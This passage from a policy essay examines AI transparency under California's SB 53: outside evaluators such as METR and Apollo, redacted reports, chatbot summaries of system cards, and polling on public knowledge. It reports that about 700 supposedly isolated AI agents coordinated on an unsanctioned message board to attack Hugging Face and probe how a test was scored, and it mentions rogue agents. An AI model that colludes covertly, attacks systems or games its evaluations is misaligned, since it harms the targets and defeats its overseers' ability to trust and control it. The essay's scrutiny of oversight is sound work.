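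Independent evaluators can see things that journalists and watchdogs can't. In August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas Fortune had reported in July that they were trying to steal the answers. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better protecting the answer key would not stop agents that are trying to learn how the test is scored.

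Companies control this kind of access. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One had been the company's contact for the evaluators METR and Redwood Research during the reviews of the attack. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. Even if that is true, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to outside evaluators.

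In the autumn, both companies made more formal arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish information that might help malicious actors or competitors, so it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

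The terms differ in ways that matter to the public. The table covers the three arrangements with the clearest published details.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Scale | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Six people with access similar to that of employees | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions |
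| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling them | Six people for four months, with limited access | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

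In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was warning by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that it might not reach a definite finding. Without the right to say so, Apollo might have had to publish an inconclusive report that readers mistook for reassurance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise set out its staff's working conditions before the assessment began.

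The largest published result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

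The assessment also shows what readers miss when they have only the company's version. The risk report Anthropic published in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was probably true, but it gave little hint that the estimate was so close to two.

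Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A citizen therefore gets an independent conclusion and an honest description of what is missing, but has to take most of the reasoning on trust.

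News coverage of the October agreement had not prepared readers for this. The headline of Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, on a French technology site, said the company would be unable to silence the evaluators, which was accurate in that the company had no veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentioned the power to redact in its first sentence, so anyone who started there would have been less surprised in November.

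Evaluators have the best access of any intermediary and usually the most cautious conclusions. They also depend most on the companies' goodwill, because neither SB 53 nor any other law required Anthropic or OpenAI to give these groups access. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which avoids the conflict of interest that damaged the credit rating agencies. But Anthropic could still decline to renew the arrangement, and an evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it.

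### Chatbots as explainers

Many people now ask a chatbot to explain the news or a long document. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

Language models can overstate findings when they summarise technical documents. In 2025, the researchers Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and most of the models went beyond the original findings even when asked for accuracy. This mistake would be especially serious in a summary of a system card, where "the model rarely deceived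 anyone in these tests" could become the much larger claim that "the model rarely deceives anyone".

The models in both studies are now well over a year old, and today's are much better at reading long documents, so error rates are probably lower. But better reading does not help when the source is bad. For example, a chatbot that searches the web for the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute may find the anonymous article about $25 million fines as easily as Fortune's report. It also can't recover what a company left out or redacted.

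A chatbot may also be explaining a report about itself, as when someone asks Claude about Anthropic's latest system card or ChatGPT about OpenAI's. The company that wrote the report also trains the model, decides how it should discuss sensitive subjects, and gains if the answer is reassuring. This is a reason for caution, but favouritism is unproven, since neither of the 2025 studies tested for it. Researchers could do so by having several companies' models summarise the same cards, then asking experts to grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote each one.

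Readers can check what a developer's chatbot says about the developer's own disclosures by asking a competitor's chatbot the same question and requesting the exact passage behind each claim. Competitors have their own interests, but models from rival companies are less likely to share the same bias. Few people will do this. Chatbots are most useful for reading disclosures when the reader already suspects that a document contains something important, and a watchdog or journalist may have to raise that suspicion first.

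### What intermediaries need from the law

Intermediaries would do better if every company reported the same things in the same order. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside groups from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each subject. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 on what access they had and 0.15 on how the company had chosen and paid them. All three METR reports in the sample scored zero on selection and payment, so METR's description of its arrangement with Anthropic in November 2026 was an improvement. Staufer and colleagues propose a standard structure that covers these subjects and includes a summary for non-technical readers.

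Lawmakers could fix the headings and leave the choice of tests to the companies. This would address the usual objection to a fixed structure, which is that the technology changes too fast. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who regards SB 53's lack of prescription as a possible strength for this reason. Readers will still need to know who checked a company's claims and who paid the checkers when today's tests are obsolete. A greater danger is that companies complete the required sections and write less about anything else.

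Companies could also publish their results as machine-readable data, which software can sort and compare without anyone copying figures from a PDF. This would take little work, because they already have the numbers, but it would also make misleading comparisons easier. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the outside tester Irregular reported that the new model succeeded in 86% of its simulated network attacks and the older GPT-5.2-thinking in 100%. Someone who saw only these figures in a spreadsheet could conclude that the older model was better at attacks, but Irregular had run the two models in different software. The file would need to include the test conditions, and journalists would have to check them before comparing results.

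In February, OpenAI announced its narrower reading of the framework in the system card for a single model, where only a very attentive reader would find it. SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify material changes to a framework, but a company can present a change as a clarification. A state archive of every version of the frameworks and cards, with the changes marked, would have helped in this case because anyone could have seen what changed and when. Such an archive might occasionally preserve a detail that helps attackers, so officials would need the power to replace a passage with a note. Some companies might also avoid useful clarifications for fear of how they would look.

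Journalists on a deadline need a page or two in plain language that lists which results got worse, which promised safeguards are missing and why, and who did the testing. A required summary could become another launch announcement. The law could reduce that risk by specifying the contents, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would cover much of the text. But a good summary could lead reporters to stop reading the full card, where Simula found the regressions that Anthropic had played down.

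None of this helps much if the important evidence is missing. A small number of vetted evaluators need a legal right to see it unredacted, rather than by invitation. This carries a serious risk, because every additional reader could leak the material, and some of it could help an attacker or a competitor. The evaluators would have to accept strict confidentiality, so the public would still see conclusions without most of the supporting evidence. The law could at least guarantee evaluators the right to reveal that a company redacted something or limited their work, which METR and Apollo had to negotiate. An official could settle disputes over particular passages.

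Somebody other than the AI companies should pay for outside assessments. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Four such assessments a year at each of three companies would need roughly six full-time people, a tiny expense compared with training a frontier model. Lawmakers could fund them from general taxation, or charge developers a levy and let a public body choose the evaluators. Either way, the government would gain influence over the evaluators, and a future governor who wanted to attract AI companies could cut the budget. Private donors would avoid that problem, but they have opinions about AI too, and companies would cite those opinions to dismiss critical reports. Finding six qualified people whom the AI companies have not already hired may also be harder than finding the money to pay them.

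## Whether the public knows more, and how to find out

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI many times in 2026, but no known survey covered what people knew about system cards, frontier AI frameworks or transparency reports. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether citizens have learned anything from these documents. The available surveys measure people's worries, their opinions about regulation, how familiar they feel with AI and, in a few cases, whether they know some basic facts.

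### Concern, opinion and trust

Most poll questions about AI ask how people feel. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About a week later, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. These answers don't show what people know, because someone who had read METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack could give the same ones as someone who had only seen a film about killer robots.

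Opinions about regulation are also a poor guide to what people know. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed supported making AI companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. California had required large developers to publish summaries of such results since January, but many of those supporters could have been unaware of the law.

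Pollsters sometimes explain a law before asking about it. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a survey on SB 53's predecessor, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, who is sceptical of AI regulation, to make them fair to both sides. The survey began by describing the bill. This is a sensible way to find out what people think of a proposal, but nobody can tell from the answers who already knew about it.

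Only 24% of adults in the September Quinnipiac University Poll had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey from earlier in the year in which 59% of Americans distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) predicted that the law would help build public trust. It has not obviously done so, but distrust is the accurate response if the companies' safeguards are weak.

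### How familiar people feel with AI

Several pollsters ask people how much they have heard about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share who had heard or read "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in February 2026. Nearly all of the increase came before SB 53 took effect. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found a similar rise in the year to August 2025. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in 2026, only about seven weeks after the law began to apply. It had also dropped a short introduction to the question, so its 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable.

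The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers more of the year. The centre asked about 1,300 adults, "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" In February and March, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 76% in June and July, a difference well within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. The share of people who felt they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI also hardly changed, from 47% in April 2025 to 45% in March 2026, according to a separate release from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup (2026) did find greater familiarity with AI in every age group, along with more negative views of it.

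These questions are too broad to detect most of what people could learn from a system card. A person who had already heard "a lot" about AI could learn that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk and still give the same answer. So the flat figures are only weak evidence that people learned nothing from the documents.

### What people know

On 7 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for and told them not to look it up. 34% chose "large language model", the technology behind chatbots, and 48% weren't sure. Even among people who used AI every day, only 41% got it right. But people can judge whether a product is safe without knowing its technical name, much as drivers can understand a crash rating without knowing what "ABS" stands for.

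In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked three multiple-choice questions of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence. About 23% got all three right.

Some people probably answered wrongly because they were rushing. About 39% of respondents in the same survey failed an attention check, which looked like a question about news habits but included an instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Lundgren and Tallberg ran the survey in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so their results are a baseline for anyone who repeats the three questions now, but none of those questions is about a company's safety practices.

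Voters are more familiar with some AI companies than others. In a March 2026 survey, 2,187 registered voters were shown a list of technology companies and asked which they had heard of (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey 2026, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*). OpenAI was familiar to 74%, Anthropic to 47% and xAI to 15%. The list included an invented company, Moros, to catch careless answers, and only 1.8% claimed to know it. Roughly half of American voters had therefore not heard of Anthropic three months before it published a 319-page system card in June, although some of them may have known its chatbot by name.

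People seem to identify more AI risks when a question describes a concrete situation. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) gave 960 American participants scenarios based on real incidents and asked what could go wrong. They identified a wide range of risks, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and may be more comfortable with technology than average. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that many Americans recognised what AI could already do, but fewer knew about some of its downsides. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in that result.

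Surveys also rarely show where people learned what they know. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether voters knew a company's name from using its products or from the news. Without that information, researchers could not trace even a large rise in knowledge to a published document.

### Why a rise in awareness would prove little

If a poll in December 2026 found that twice as many Americans as a year earlier could describe a safety failure at an AI company, disclosure laws would not necessarily be the cause. The Hugging Face break-in, California's lawsuit against OpenAI and a stream of new models also filled the news between the two dates. The September Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

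Public opinion can also move quickly for reasons unrelated to safety documents. Between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, though no frontier AI disclosure law concerns where companies build data centres. The second survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so its results exclude most of the effect of that news.

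A comparison group would help. Imagine that the share of people who can describe a safety failure rises from 20% to 35% in California and from 20% to 33% in the rest of the country. National news probably explains most of the rise in California, because it reached both groups. Only the remaining two points could be due to something specific to California. The comparison would be imperfect, because anyone in the country can read what SB 53 makes companies publish. If the law informed Texans as much as Californians, the comparison would show no effect.

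Besides comparing places, researchers could compare questions whose answers appeared mainly in system cards with questions whose answers were widely reported in the news. If correct answers rose equally for both, general coverage of AI would be a likelier cause than disclosure. Including a few invented facts, like Moros in the company survey, would show how many people were guessing or pretending to know.

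Researchers would need to show that a company would have left a fact out of its document without SB 53 before crediting the law with a reader's learning it.

### Three studies and what each view predicts

Three studies would settle much of the dispute over whether disclosure informs citizens. The first would count the readers of companies' transparency pages, the second would test what people learn from different formats, and the third would measure public knowledge before and after California releases its first summary of AI incidents. The table lists the results that supporters of each view should expect.

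| View | Traffic to transparency pages | Experiment with different formats | Survey around the incident summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens will not read or use disclosures | Almost no visitors, most of whom leave within seconds | People given a system card know hardly more than people given nothing | No measurable change |
| A few expert readers are enough | Few visitors, but some read for hours and later write about what they found | The news story informs people at least as well as the card | Knowledge rises where journalists cover the summary |
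| A short standard format can inform people directly | Few people open long documents, but many read a short notice shown when they sign up | The one-page summary produces the most correct answers | Knowledge rises if the summary gives a few clear, comparable figures |
| Disclosure can misinform | No firm prediction, since a link can reassure people who never open it | Trust rises even when the document describes poor safeguards | More people wrongly think that incidents are rare or that the state tests models |

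### Counting readers

AI companies could do the first study now, because their servers already record visits. Outside researchers could instead recruit people willing to share their browsing records, similar to the method Bakos and colleagues used for software licences. But if only one user in 1,000 opens a transparency page, a panel of 10,000 people would contain about ten readers, too few to learn much about them.

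A low percentage of users opening the document would not by itself show whether the sceptics or the people who rely on experts are right. If a chatbot has 100 million users, one in 1,000 is still 100,000 people. Researchers would also need to know how long visitors stayed, whether they came back, and whether passages from the document later appeared in news reports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view would fit 100,000 visits of ten seconds each, but 200 long visits followed by several good articles would support their critics.

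Counting a system card's readers is difficult. Search engines and AI agents load web pages too, so researchers would have to exclude automated visits. If someone downloads the card as a PDF, the company's server can't record whether they read it. A person who asks a chatbot to explain the card may never visit the page. A web version that records how far people scroll would give better figures, and the company could publish totals without revealing what any individual had read.

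Traffic data would show only whether the document reached people. The second study matters more because a visitor who spends ten minutes on a page may still leave with a serious misunderstanding.

### Testing what people learn

In the second study, researchers would randomly assign people to read a system card, a one-page summary of it, a news story about it, or nothing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in education, interest in AI and exposure to other news, so a large difference in knowledge afterwards must come from what they read. The supermarket experiment by Bogucka and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so it could not show how much either document taught people.

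Participants should be free to stop reading whenever they like. Paying 690 people to finish a card that takes four hours to read would produce about 2,800 hours of unusually careful reading, which would reveal little about ordinary citizens. The results should include everyone assigned the card, even those who give up on the first page. Otherwise they would overrepresent patient readers and make the card look more informative than it is.

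The factual questions could ask who ran a test, what the model did wrong, and whether the danger had grown since the previous model. They should offer "don't know" as an answer or let people reply in their own words. With four options and no "don't know", about 25% of people who guessed would be right. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether people had remembered anything long enough to use it in a vote.

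Calibrated trust means trusting a company more when it deserves it and less when it doesn't. To measure it, the researchers could write two versions of each document, one describing strong test results and safeguards and the other describing weak ones. If readers rate their trust at 60 out of 100 after the strong version and 40 after the weak one, they have noticed the difference. If they rate it at 55 after either version, and people who read nothing rate it at 45, then reading the document raises trust regardless of its contents, as O'Neill would fear. With only one version, the researchers could not tell these two outcomes apart.

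### How many people the experiment needs

The experiment has to be large because few people are likely to know the answers. Suppose 10% of people who read nothing answer a question correctly, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 15% among people who read the summary. They would need about 690 people in each group. The standard approximation is:

> People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 682

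Rounding up to 690 leaves a small margin. With 690 people in each group, the researchers should expect about 69 correct answers from people who read nothing and about 104 from people who read the summary, a gap of around 35. Chance would typically shift that gap by about 12 in either direction, for example because one group happened to include a few more people who follow AI closely.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. To keep to that limit here, they would have to treat any gap smaller than about 24 people as possible luck. The 1.96 in the formula sets this cut-off. If the summary raises the figure to 15%, the gap will vary around 35 from one experiment to the next, and it will be larger than 24 about four times out of five. This 80% chance of detecting a real effect is called the study's power, and the 0.84 in the formula comes from it.

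With only 100 people in each group, the same experiment would miss the improvement about four times out of five, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that there was none. Smaller effects need much larger samples, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% would take about 2,500 people per group.

The study would need at least 2,760 people in four groups of 690, about twice as many as in each Annenberg Public Policy Center survey. The researchers would be comparing each of three kinds of document with no document, and any of the three comparisons could produce a false positive. Keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would take about 910 people per group. The researchers would need still more to tell a good summary from a good news story if the two differed by only a couple of points.

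### Before and after the first incident summary

California could publish its first yearly incident summary as early as 1 January 2027, so to be safe, researchers would have to survey people's prior beliefs in December 2026. Carnegie California (2025) published a survey of the state's residents' views on AI just after Newsom signed SB 53, but a fair test needs questions about the incidents themselves.

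Interviewing the same people twice would make changes easier to detect because their backgrounds stay the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,241 of its 1,330 spring respondents again in the summer. The margin of error for the change in these people's opposition to data centres was about 3.5 points, compared with almost 5 points for an ordinary comparison between surveys. However, a question about incident reports may prompt people to look them up, so the second round should include some new respondents.

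Two surveys alone would not show whether disclosure caused a change in what the public knows. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5 in the share of adults who had experienced cyber incidents. But the two polls could not have shown whether attacks rose for one reason and fell for another over the summer. In California, researchers could email the incident summary to a randomly chosen half of their panel. The difference between the halves would show what people learn from being sent the summary, and the change over time in the other half would show what the public learns without the email.

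The researchers would also have to take their correct answers from the statute, because even expert summaries of SB 53 can be wrong. The law requires companies to report severe incidents to the authorities, keeps those reports confidential, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, told its readers that the incidents are "disclosed to the public" after companies report them, and that fines reach $10 million for repeated violations.

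The most revealing question to ask people would be how often AI companies lost control of their models in 2026. The state says the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, so the first summary could truthfully list no critical safety incidents for that year. Readers who had followed the news would know that the zero was misleading, but others could conclude that nothing had gone wrong, and would then be worse informed than if they had not read the summary.
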